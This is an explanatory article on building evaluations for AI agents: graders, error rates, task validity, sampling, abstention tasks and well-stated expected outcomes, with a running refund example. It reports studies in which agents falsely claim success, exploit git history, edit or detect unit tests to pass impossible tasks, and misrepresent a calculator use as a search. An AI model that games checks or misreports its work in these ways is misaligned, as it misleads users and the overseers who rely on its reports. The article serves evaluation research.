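# Designing evaluation tasks for AI systems: expected outcomes, acceptable alternatives and deliberate failure cases

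## Tasks, graders and the two ways a grade can be wrong

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it tasks and applying a rule to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Developers use evaluations to find out whether a new version improves on the old one, buyers use them to compare products, and governments use them to judge what the most advanced models can do. The result is usually a single success rate, which depends on which tasks the evaluator chose and how well the rule tells good work from bad. Readers can't detect a mistake in either from the success rate alone.

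In older evaluations, models mostly answered questions and graders checked the answers. Newer evaluations increasingly test agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, for example to search a database, edit files or issue a payment. Agents are harder to grade because there may be no single answer to compare with a key, only a series of actions and a changed environment.

### The parts of an evaluation

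Evaluations have much the same parts everywhere, though papers name them differently. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a fairly standard list. A *task* is one test, with an instruction, a starting environment and criteria for success. Each attempt produces a *submission*, which is whatever gets graded, such as an answer, a code patch, a log or a database. Evaluators normally make several attempts at each task because models behave differently from run to run. The *transcript* is the full record of an attempt, including its messages, tool calls and results. The *final state* is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. The *grader* is the program, language model or person that judges the submission. Many papers call it a "verifier", and roboticists call it a "success checker". A *suite* is a collection of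 tasks with a common aim, such as testing how a customer-support agent handles refunds, cancellations and escalations.

The transcript and the final state can contradict each other. A flight-booking agent may say "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation, and the passenger needs the reservation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts how often this happens on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark whose grader checks the final state of the environment. Of 1,730 failed attempts, 616 ended with the agent claiming it had done the job. The share was between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer can check the state independently in the telecom tasks, which may explain the difference, but this is a guess because only one domain has this feature. Advani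 classified the closing messages by matching stock phrases, which is a crude method, but a hand check of 200 messages agreed with the classification 91.5% of the time.

Agents that control robots also claim to have completed tasks they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of the failed episodes with Claude Code and 70.9% of those with Codex (coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI) ended in a claim of completion. The camera frames the agents had received often showed the failure. A fresh model given only the last of these frames identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

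Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* that a run that fails and claims success counts the same in a success rate as one that fails and admits it. They check the agent's claim separately, comparing it with a fresh run of the grader on the saved output rather than with the recorded score. If the claim conflicts with the recorded score, either the agent's report or the score could be wrong.

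### Order 118

Suppose an agent handles customer service for an online shop, and a customer asks it to refund order 118, which cost $40. Shop policy requires the agent to read the refund rules and verify the customer's identity before it refunds anything. The money must go back to the original payment method, no other record may change, and the agent must confirm the refund to the customer afterwards.

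A grader can check part of this from the final state of the database, which should show a $40 refund to the original card and no stray changes elsewhere. But the orders and payments look the same whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity, so the grader needs the transcript to tell whether the agent read the rules, checked the identity and confirmed at the end. Anthropic's guide sketches a similar refund task that uses both sources. One check confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, another searches the transcript for the calls that verify identity and send a confirmation, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy.

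Each kind of grader has its own weakness. A program can query the refund table in milliseconds and will give the same verdict every time, but it can reject a correct confirmation because the wording doesn't match the expected pattern. A language model can handle any wording, but it can mistake confident wording for evidence. Advani tested whether five models could tell false successes from real ones on τ²-bench, in some runs giving them the full task specification. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The five included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are old models by now, and newer ones may do better. A human expert is slow and expensive, but remains the standard against which people calibrate the other graders.

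Cost pushes evaluators towards automated scoring. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an intergovernmental network on AI measurement, warns that automation favours tasks that a machine can score easily over tasks that measure what the evaluator wants to know. It also asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

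### The grader as a classifier

A grader passes or fails each submission, and each submission is actually either correct or wrong, so there are four possible combinations. For example, a simple grading program for order 118 passes a submission if the database shows a $40 refund to the original card, nothing else in the database has changed, and the agent's last message contains the string "$40".

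| | The submission is correct | The submission is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader passes it** | Correct acceptance: the agent follows the whole policy and closes with "I have refunded $40 to your card." | False acceptance: the agent never verifies the customer's identity, then issues the right refund and sends the same message. |
| **The grader fails it** | False rejection: the agent follows the whole policy and closes with "Your forty dollars are on their way back to your card." | Correct rejection: the agent writes "I have refunded $40 to your card" and refunds nothing. |

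A *false acceptance* is a wrong submission that the grader passes, and a *false rejection* is a correct submission that it fails. This program makes both errors. It doesn't test for the identity check that the policy requires, so it can pass wrong submissions, and it insists on a particular way of writing the amount, which the policy does not require, so it can fail correct ones. The two problems are separate, so tightening the string match would not fix the missing identity check.

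Real graders make both kinds of error. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the success checkers of three simulated robot benchmarks. A language-model agent read each task's instruction and the checker's code, proposed situations in which the two might disagree, and staged them in the simulator. A second model, which never saw the code, judged from rendered images whether the robot had carried out the instruction. The team confirmed 61 distinct defects from 568 proposed situations across 142 tasks, of which 40 were false acceptances and 21 were false rejections. One checker passed a robot that was told to shake a bottle but only lifted it three centimetres. Another failed a robot that picked up two bottles as instructed, because the checker also required the bottles to be at the centre of the table.

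RoboCasa365 had 17 false acceptances and one false rejection, mostly because its checkers omit conditions, while RoboDojo had three false acceptances and nine false rejections, mostly because its checkers add conditions. These counts come from a targeted search for flaws, so they do not measure how often an ordinary attempt runs into one. A flaw can survive validation by an expert demonstration, which tests only one route to success. RoboTwin 2.0, for instance, keeps a test configuration only if its scripted expert passes.

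Two rates describe a grader's behaviour, one for each column of the table:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{correct submissions that the grader passes}}{\text{all correct submissions}}$$

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{\text{wrong submissions that the grader fails}}{\text{all wrong submissions}}$$

The false rejection rate (1 minus sensitivity) is the share of correct answers that the grader fails, and the false acceptance rate (1 minus specificity) is the share of incorrect answers that it passes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, compares a language-model grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers. Per 1,000 answers, the grader and the humans both accepted 612 and both rejected 271. The grader failed 108 answers that the humans accepted and passed 9 that they rejected. The paper reports the false rejections as 10.8% of all cases, but they are 15% of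 the 720 answers that the humans accepted as correct. Sensitivity is therefore 0.85 and specificity 0.97. The grader is strict and tends to fail answers that are accurate but underspecified.

Many papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but people disagree about what counts as a positive. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, a false positive is clean work that the grader marks as faulty. Writers on agent benchmarks more often use the term for an undeserved pass. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

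### Task validity and outcome validity

An evaluation can mislead even when its grader is right about every submission. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions. *Task validity* holds when a system can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the evaluator wants to measure. *Outcome validity* holds when the grade correctly reflects whether the system solved the task. False acceptances and false rejections violate outcome validity.

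Outcome validity can fail even when the task itself is sound. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug report from a software project and grades its patch by running unit tests. The task is sound because solving it requires the ability to fix bugs. But the unit tests can miss cases, and Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct patch.

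Task validity can fail even when the grader is correct. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the git history (the log of past changes to the code) left behind by earlier attempts. If a model copies a working solution from that history, the grader is right to pass the code, but the pass doesn't show whether the model could have written it.

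The "only if" half of the definition rules out shortcuts like this one, and the "if" half rules out impossible tasks. Suppose the shop's identity-check service is down during the test, so no agent can refund order 118 within policy. The grader correctly fails every attempt, but the result looks like a lack of ability. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) points out that when no agent has passed a task, the cause may be real difficulty, but it may also be a vague instruction, a broken reference solution (the known-correct answer supplied with the task) or an unreliable environment. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

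Some faults fit under either heading. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity in their introduction but list it under outcome checks in their results. Both are defensible, because the kind of fault is undetermined until someone writes down what counts as success. If success means leaving the database unchanged, the idle agent succeeded and the task is too easy. If success means telling the customer that the airline will not change the ticket, the idle agent failed and the grade is wrong.

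### Measuring how good a grader is

A grader's accuracy is the share of submissions with known labels that it grades correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure when most of the labels are the same. If 90% of the submissions are correct, a grader that passes every submission is right 90% of the time.

*Balanced accuracy* repairs this by giving each column of the table equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2}$$

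The pass-everything grader has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a position paper mostly from Meta, gives a less extreme example with two language-model graders that look for policy violations. The test set had 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. Grader A caught 63 of the violations and grader B only 47, but B raised fewer false alarms. Because harmless responses vastly outnumbered violations, B had higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), even though A had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Balanced accuracy gives the better ranking if the aim is to compare how often different models produce violations, which is the use Collot and colleagues have in mind. If a lawyer had to spend an hour on every false alarm, B might still be the better choice.

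*Cohen's kappa* starts from a different place. It compares two raters without assuming that either is right, and it asks how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares each rater passes. So $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both passed items at random, each at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

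Two graders can each agree with a human expert on 90 submissions out of 100 and still have different values of $\kappa$. In one test, the expert finds 50 submissions correct and 50 wrong, and the grader passes 45 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The expert and the grader each pass half, so $p_e=0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.5$ and $\kappa=(0.9-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.8$. In the other test, the expert finds 90 correct and the grader passes all 100, so $p_e=1\times0.9+0\times0.1=0.9$ and $\kappa=(0.9-0.9)/(1-0.9)=0$.

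| | Evenly split labels | 90% correct, grader always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements in 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.8 | 0 |

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a statistical guide for medical researchers, suggests interpreting kappa through disagreements instead, which is often easier. With evenly split labels, chance would produce 50 disagreements and the raters had 10, a fifth as many, so kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. With the pass-everything grader, chance would produce 10 disagreements and there were 10, so kappa is 0.

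The gap between raw agreement and kappa is large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language-model graders on MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations with human preference labels, and raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every one of them. The best grader agreed with the labels 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. (The paper puts the gap down to balanced labels. That looks backwards: balanced labels in two classes give a chance agreement of 50%, and these figures imply about 69%, which points to skewed ones.)

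Kappa is also hard to interpret when one label is rare. In *AdversaBench* (2026), two language-model graders agreed on 87% of items but had a kappa of −0.05. Both graders failed nearly every item, so chance would produce about 87% agreement. One grader passed a single item and the other passed three, and with so few passes, the negative kappa means that they never passed the same item. The negative value reflects real disagreement, but on only four items, so it is weak evidence about either grader.

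Collot and colleagues object more broadly to using kappa to choose graders. They argue that if the true labels are known, correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant and what matters is accuracy on each class. That seems right for submissions deliberately built to be correct or wrong, because their labels are not in dispute. When a grader can only be compared with a second fallible rater, kappa is still useful, provided the same two raters score every item. Caban (2026) insists on that condition in *Measurement Without Validity*, and rotating panels of graders do not meet it. Caban adds that raters who share a distorted view of the work can agree perfectly and both be wrong. For example, two graders that rely on the agent's closing message would have a kappa of 1 on order 118, and both would pass the agent that refunded nothing.

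## Choosing tasks that represent the work

A shop that reads "the agent passed 70% of refund tasks" will expect the agent to handle about 70% of its own refund requests correctly. That expectation can be badly wrong if the tasks differ from the requests that customers send.

### Representativeness

A set of tasks is *representative* of a population of work if success rates on the set are good estimates of success rates in the population. Whether a set is representative therefore depends on the population. Requests sampled from a shop's chat log in March may represent that month's chat requests well, but not phone calls or returns after Christmas. Nobody can check whether a set is representative unless the evaluator names the population.

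A set of tasks is representative if it contains each kind of request about as often as the real work does. People often confuse this with difficulty (how often systems fail the tasks), diversity (how many kinds of work the tasks span) or realism (how closely each task resembles the real job). Fifty genuine disputes over stolen cards would be realistic and probably hard, but they don't represent refund work if stolen cards come up in one request out of 200. A set with one task for every heading in the shop's refund manual is diverse but not representative, because it has as many tasks for rare requests as for common ones.

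*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with US employment. A language model matched the benchmark tasks to occupations and skills in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management gets 1.4% of the tasks and legal work 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of work. WebShop, a shopping benchmark, has 12,251 tasks that touch 8.7% of the work domains, while GDPval has 220 tasks by professionals that touch 47.8%. These percentages measure only coverage, since a single task is enough to touch a domain. US employment is also only one possible basis for comparison, and a company that sells coding agents has good reason to test them on code.

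A test has *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, if it measures the ability it names. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. It treats the items in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was already at hand. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam. Because students sit it without calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger ones. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

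Good sampling does not guarantee construct validity. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require a particular output format, and a model can fail only because it gets the format wrong. If the refund tasks required a rigid report that the shop never uses, even a random sample of requests would measure report-writing as well as skill at handling refunds.

### From a population to a set of tasks

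The evaluator first names the population, for example "refund requests sent to the shop's chat service in the last three months", and then finds a list to draw from, which statisticians call a *sampling frame*. Frames usually have gaps. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random, but their frame left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with a file attached, so they describe their results as most representative of the remaining traffic.

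Usage records show how often each kind of request occurs. Bug reports and support queues show what went wrong. Anthropic recommends both as sources of tasks but warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, similarly notes that real requests preserve the real files and records, but that their coverage depends on the source and on how the evaluator filters it. It makes sense to base the proportion of each kind of task on usage records and to use bug reports for cases that a random sample would miss.

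A table of request types and conditions then shows where tasks are missing. The example below uses an invented log of 1,000 refund requests and a limit of 50 tasks. Order 118 belongs in the top left cell.

| | Order eligible, identity confirmed (refund) | Identity check fails (refuse) | Already refunded (change nothing, explain) | Two orders match (ask which) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole order** | 620 requests, 12 tasks | 40 requests, 6 tasks | 50 requests, 6 tasks | 60 requests, 6 tasks |
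| **One item** | 180 requests, 8 tasks | 20 requests, 4 tasks | 0 requests, 4 tasks | 30 requests, 4 tasks |

Fifty requests drawn at random from this log would include about one single-item request with a failed identity check. One task can't reveal much, so that cell of the table has four. The log has no request for a second refund on the same item, perhaps because the shop's old web form blocked such requests. An agent that accepts free text could receive one, so the evaluator writes four such tasks by hand.

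The set now contains far too many rare cases to be representative as it stands. Weights correct for this. If $\hat p_h$ is the pass rate in cell $h$ and $w_h$ is that cell's share of the log, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat p=\sum_h w_h\,\hat p_h$$

Suppose the agent passes all 12 whole-order refunds, 7 of the 8 single-item refunds and half of the tasks in every other cell. It has passed 34 of 50 tasks, or 68%, but the weighted estimate is 88%. The 88% is the better forecast of what customers will see, because the 68% depends on a mix of tasks that the evaluator chose for convenience. However, the 88% doesn't show that the agent mishandles half of the people who fail the identity check, so the evaluator should also publish the results for each cell. The hand-written cell has no weight until such requests appear in the log, but a failure there is still worth fixing.

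Some evaluators may prefer to weight by the harm an error would do, since paying a thief is worse than annoying an honest customer. That is a sensible measure, but the result is no longer a success rate.

### Cases where the agent should hold back

Three of the four columns in the table call for no refund. A test set without them would reward an agent that refunds everybody. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it built tests of web search for Claude. The team wanted the model to search for things like the weather and to answer from memory when asked who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind of question risks producing a model that searches for almost everything, so the team tested both, and still needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide from Google (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), includes a sample test that passes if the agent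 searches the web when asked about the weather in Mountain View. The test is reasonable, but an agent that searches for everything would pass it, so it needs to be paired with a test that passes only if the agent answers without searching.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 real bug reports after applying the correct fix, so the agents should have left the code alone. The agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. When told to reproduce the bug first and to abstain if there was nothing to fix, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 88.5% of the time, up from 60.5%.

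The new instruction improved results on those tasks, but it also made the model more likely to leave faulty code alone. The team tested this with 150 reports where a weaker model had left a faulty fix and the code still needed work. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of these with the plain prompt and in 93.6% with the new one. On tasks with ordinary, untouched bugs, success rates stayed within the margin of error, so a set with only clear cases on each side would have missed the problem. The refund set needs borderline cases for the same reason, such as an order where the shop has already refunded one item and the customer now wants a refund for another.

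Matched pairs of tasks show more clearly whether an agent can tell when to act and when not to. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. The agent should carry out one version and decline or ask for clarification in the other, for instance because a detail is missing, two records conflict or a tool has failed. It earns credit only if it gets both right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $q$ gets both right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%.

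The 17 models averaged 80.6% on the versions that called for action and 59.1% on the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 got almost the same share of pairs right (59.5% and 59.4%), but Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of the rest, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. A shop that fears wrongful refunds might choose a different model from one that fears slow service, and a single score would not help either shop decide. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are probably out of date.

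The criteria for these tasks must include what the agent tells the user. In 17.8% of the runs where Liu and colleagues wanted the agent to abstain, it took no harmful action but also never declined or asked anything. When a customer fails the identity check on order 118, the criteria should require that the database is unchanged and that the agent tells the customer the refund did not go ahead.

### Tasks that cannot be solved

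Evaluators can use tasks with no legitimate solution to see whether an agent admits that it can't solve them or cheats. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the unit tests of existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. If the specification implies that a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. The agent had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that it had broken the rules, and the ideal score was 0%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench, sometimes by editing the tests and sometimes by writing code that detected them.

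In another version of the benchmark, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when the model could stop and flag the task for a human. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. These are 2025 models, but a test of whether an agent will admit defeat should probably still give it a way to do so. The test should also record whether the agent used that option, because a weak agent that tries to cheat and fails will score 0%, just like one that admits defeat.

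Evaluators also make unsolvable tasks by accident, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats such "broken problems" as a standard threat to validity. Better criteria can make some of these tasks usable. Order 118 is still a fair task when the shop's identity service is down, provided the criteria require the agent to explain the delay and hand the case to a person. Evaluators also need to check that deliberately impossible tasks are in fact impossible. Zhong and colleagues ran the original correct patch and an empty patch against each altered SWE-bench test, expecting both to fail. They discarded 8.8% of the tasks in one version because one of the patches passed.

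Unsolvable tasks test the agent, while a known-bad submission, which the evaluator makes wrong on purpose, tests the grader. For order 118, it might be a transcript with the identity check removed, which the grader should fail. This test doesn't require running an agent, and its result should not count toward any agent's success rate.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly random sample of tasks gives a somewhat different pass rate from the population. If the agent attempts each of $n$ independently drawn tasks once and its true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the pass rate is

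$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples land within two standard errors of the truth. At a success rate of 70%, this gives:

| Tasks | Standard error (percentage points) | Where about 95% of pass rates fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 50% to 90% |
| 50 | 6.5 | 57% to 83% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 64% to 76% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 66% to 74% |

Few benchmark papers address this. Only 16% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

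The formula applies when the tasks represent a wider population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines *generalized accuracy* as success in that population and *benchmark accuracy* as success on the fixed set of questions. Two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy even when there is too little evidence to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy.

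Repeating the same tasks helps with only part of the error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes evaluation as sampling at two levels: the evaluator draws tasks, then draws attempts at each task. If $B$ is the variance of the true success rate between tasks, $W$ is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and the agent makes $k$ attempts at each, then

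$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{B+W/k}{n}}$$

With 50 tasks, $B=0.10$ and $W=0.11$, one attempt per task gives the 6.5 points in the table. Ten attempts per task reduce this to 4.7, and more attempts cannot reduce it below 4.5. Repeated attempts are more useful for comparing two agents on a fixed benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that it takes about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

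The standard error formula is unreliable in small samples. If an agent passes 50 tasks out of 50, the estimated standard error is zero, yet an agent that fails 5% of the time would also pass all 50 in about one run out of 13. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation below a few hundred tasks and recommends Bayesian intervals or classical ones better suited to small samples.

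Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, on the grounds that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A set of 50 tasks can detect a large effect. If a new version raises the true success rate from 40% to 70%, and each version attempts its own sample of 50 tasks, the 30-point difference is about three times its standard error of 9.5 points. A rise from 70% to 75% would be too small to distinguish from noise with that many tasks. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,250 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) bases the number on how big a difference matters, which groups of tasks the set must cover, which errors are tolerable, and how often the evaluator may leave a comparison undecided.

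### Sets built from past failures

Drawing tasks from real failures, the second half of Anthropic's advice, introduces a bias that adding more tasks won't remove. Suppose 900 of a shop's 1,000 requests are simple and the agent handles 95% of them, while the other 100 are complicated and it handles 40%. It fails 45 simple requests and 60 complicated ones, so complicated requests make up 57% of the failures but only 10% of the work. If the shop turns all 105 failures into tasks and runs the same agent again, it will pass about 64% of them, compared with its overall success rate of 89.5%.

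That 64% is far below the agent's real success rate. It can also look like an improvement from zero, although nobody has improved the agent, because many of the original failures were bad luck. A developer who had changed the prompt in the meantime might wrongly credit the change. Running the old version again on the same tasks avoids this mistake.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automatically builds tasks from failures. It searches 252,557 recorded sessions with deployed agents for a specified bad behaviour, such as claiming that tests passed without running them. It cuts the record just before the agent misbehaves, and another model continues from there for one turn, which three language models then grade. This produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 tasks. In 84 of 100 sampled tasks, both human annotators confirmed that the original agent had shown the specified behaviour.

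Nine leading models passed only 26.7% of the tasks on average. Every task begins at a point where an earlier agent went wrong, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the models behave well at work. In 57% of failed responses, the model avoided repeating the bad behaviour but didn't meet the rest of the standard. The tasks are much more useful for locating weaknesses. Models passed 67.9% of those that needed a well-formed tool call but 8.1% of those that needed a check before proceeding, which is the kind of step that order 118 depends on.

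Williams and colleagues compared a failure-based set with a representative one as ways to predict, before release, whether a new model would misbehave more or less often than the last. The first method used prompts that had previously induced misbehaviour, and the second used the new model to replay a random sample of recent conversations. Among 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the failure-based prompts in 7, which is close to chance. The gap is large, though it is based on few cases.

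Even with a random sample, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, partly because many of them barely changed. The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later found 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real tools rather than to the choice of conversations.

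Outsiders rarely have recent records to sample from. When OpenAI replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. OpenAI had expected the WildChat conversations to under-represent sensitive uses and miss newer ones, because people had shared them voluntarily and some years earlier.

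Random samples are also poor at catching rare faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages and keeps targeted tests for anything rarer. A shop with a few thousand refunds a year has far fewer cases to sample, so it can miss faults that are much more common than that. It could test the system on its file of past failures before every release and estimate the system's success rate from a fresh random sample of requests every few months.

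## Stating the expected outcome

Once the evaluator has chosen a request such as order 118, someone has to write down the *expected outcome*, a condition for success that any submission either meets or fails. A *reference solution* is a single submission that meets this condition. It shows only one way to succeed, so comparing every submission with it is no substitute for stating the expected outcome.

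The reference solution for order 118 might be a transcript in which the agent reads the refund rules, verifies the customer with an emailed code, issues one refund of $40 and writes "I have refunded $40 to your card." Shop policy doesn't require an emailed code or that exact sentence, so neither belongs in the expected outcome.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, put the same distinction in mathematical form. Vero is a benchmark in which coding agents write software and prove that it meets its specifications. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language that can check them. Each specification is a condition on any implementation whatsoever. One of them, for a small bank ledger, amounts to this:

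$$\text{for every account } i \text{ and ledger } L:\quad \neg\,\text{exists}(i,L)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{balance}(i,\text{create}(i,L))=0$$

The condition is that a newly created account has a balance of zero. The benchmark includes a reference program, but an agent's program can work completely differently and still satisfy the condition.

### Rules for a well-stated outcome

The grader should check only what the agent could infer from the task. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If the instruction asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it at one particular path, an agent can write a correct script and fail because it saved the script somewhere else.

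The rule allows requirements that the instruction doesn't state, as long as a competent person would see them. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice problems that nobody has pointed out. In one task, a manager has to set goals for an employee who is building a legal case. The criteria require goals that the employee can meet alone, because the employee could blame teammates if a shared goal was missed. An expert could work out that requirement from the situation, whereas a requirement to use an arbitrary file path would have to be stated.

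*MAC-Bench* (2026) applied the rule by having reviewers trace each of the 283 goals in its 48 tasks to a passage in the material that the agents receive. An evaluator could do the same for order 118 by writing the relevant sentence of the request or the policy next to each check. If a check has no such sentence, the evaluator should either remove the check or change the instructions.

Two experts should also reach the same verdict independently, which is Anthropic's test of a good task. If they don't, the grade depends on which of them wrote the grader. For example, two managers at the shop might disagree about whether an automatic email from the payment system counts as confirming the refund. The shop's policy needs to settle this before anyone grades an agent on it.

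The evaluator should run a reference solution to confirm that it passes the grader. A pass proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct submission, but not that it accepts other correct ones.

Finally, the expected outcome has to cover side effects as well as the goal. An agent asked to refund order 118 could do so by refunding every order in the database, and checking only order 118 would miss the error. Coding benchmarks usually handle this by rerunning older tests to see whether the new code has broken anything. *AM-Bench* (2026) writes the principle as $J=T\wedge S$, where success $J$ requires both that the agent completed the task ($T$) and that it respected the restrictions ($S$).

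### Order 118 as a list of checks

The grader for order 118 can take a snapshot of the database before the agent starts and compare it with the final state. This comparison and the transcript are enough to check the whole policy.

| Check | Evidence | Examples of what it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Completed refunds to the card that paid for order 118 total $40, and no money went anywhere else | Refund records, and the payment record in the first snapshot | No refund, a double refund, store credit |
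| Nothing else changed, apart from order 118's refund status and the system logs | Both snapshots | A refund on another order, an altered address |
| The agent read the refund rules, and did so before issuing any refund | Transcript | A refund issued from guesswork |
| The agent verified the customer's identity, and did so before issuing any refund | Transcript | A refund to a stranger |
| After the refund, the agent told the customer that it had gone through | Transcript | Silence, or a confirmation sent too early |

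The first check adds up the refunds instead of looking for a single $40 record, because two $20 refunds would also meet the policy. It takes the card from the first snapshot because an agent could replace the card on file and then refund the new one. The second check lists permitted changes because a refund normally updates the order's status and writes to a log, so a grader that allowed no other changes would fail the reference solution.

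A submission succeeds only if it passes all five checks. The last three concern the order of the agent's steps, which a later section covers.

### Partial credit

An evaluator could instead award a fifth of the marks for each check. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, arguing that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see what to fix, but it can be misleading as an overall score.

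| What the agent does | Partial credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the identity check and does everything else correctly | 80% | Fail |
| Reads the rules and verifies the customer, but the payment system returns an error and the agent says so | 60% | Fail |
| Does nothing | 20% | Fail |

Partial credit gives a higher score to the agent that may have paid a thief than to the one that honestly reported an error. It also gives points to an idle agent for leaving the database unchanged. Different weights could fix the ranking, but the evaluator would have to justify them.

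*KWBench* avoids this with mandatory criteria. A submission that fails any of them scores zero. One that passes them all scores

$$0.40+0.35\,\bar g+0.25\,\bar i$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria that it meets. For order 118, all five checks would be mandatory, and extra marks could go to a clear and friendly message.

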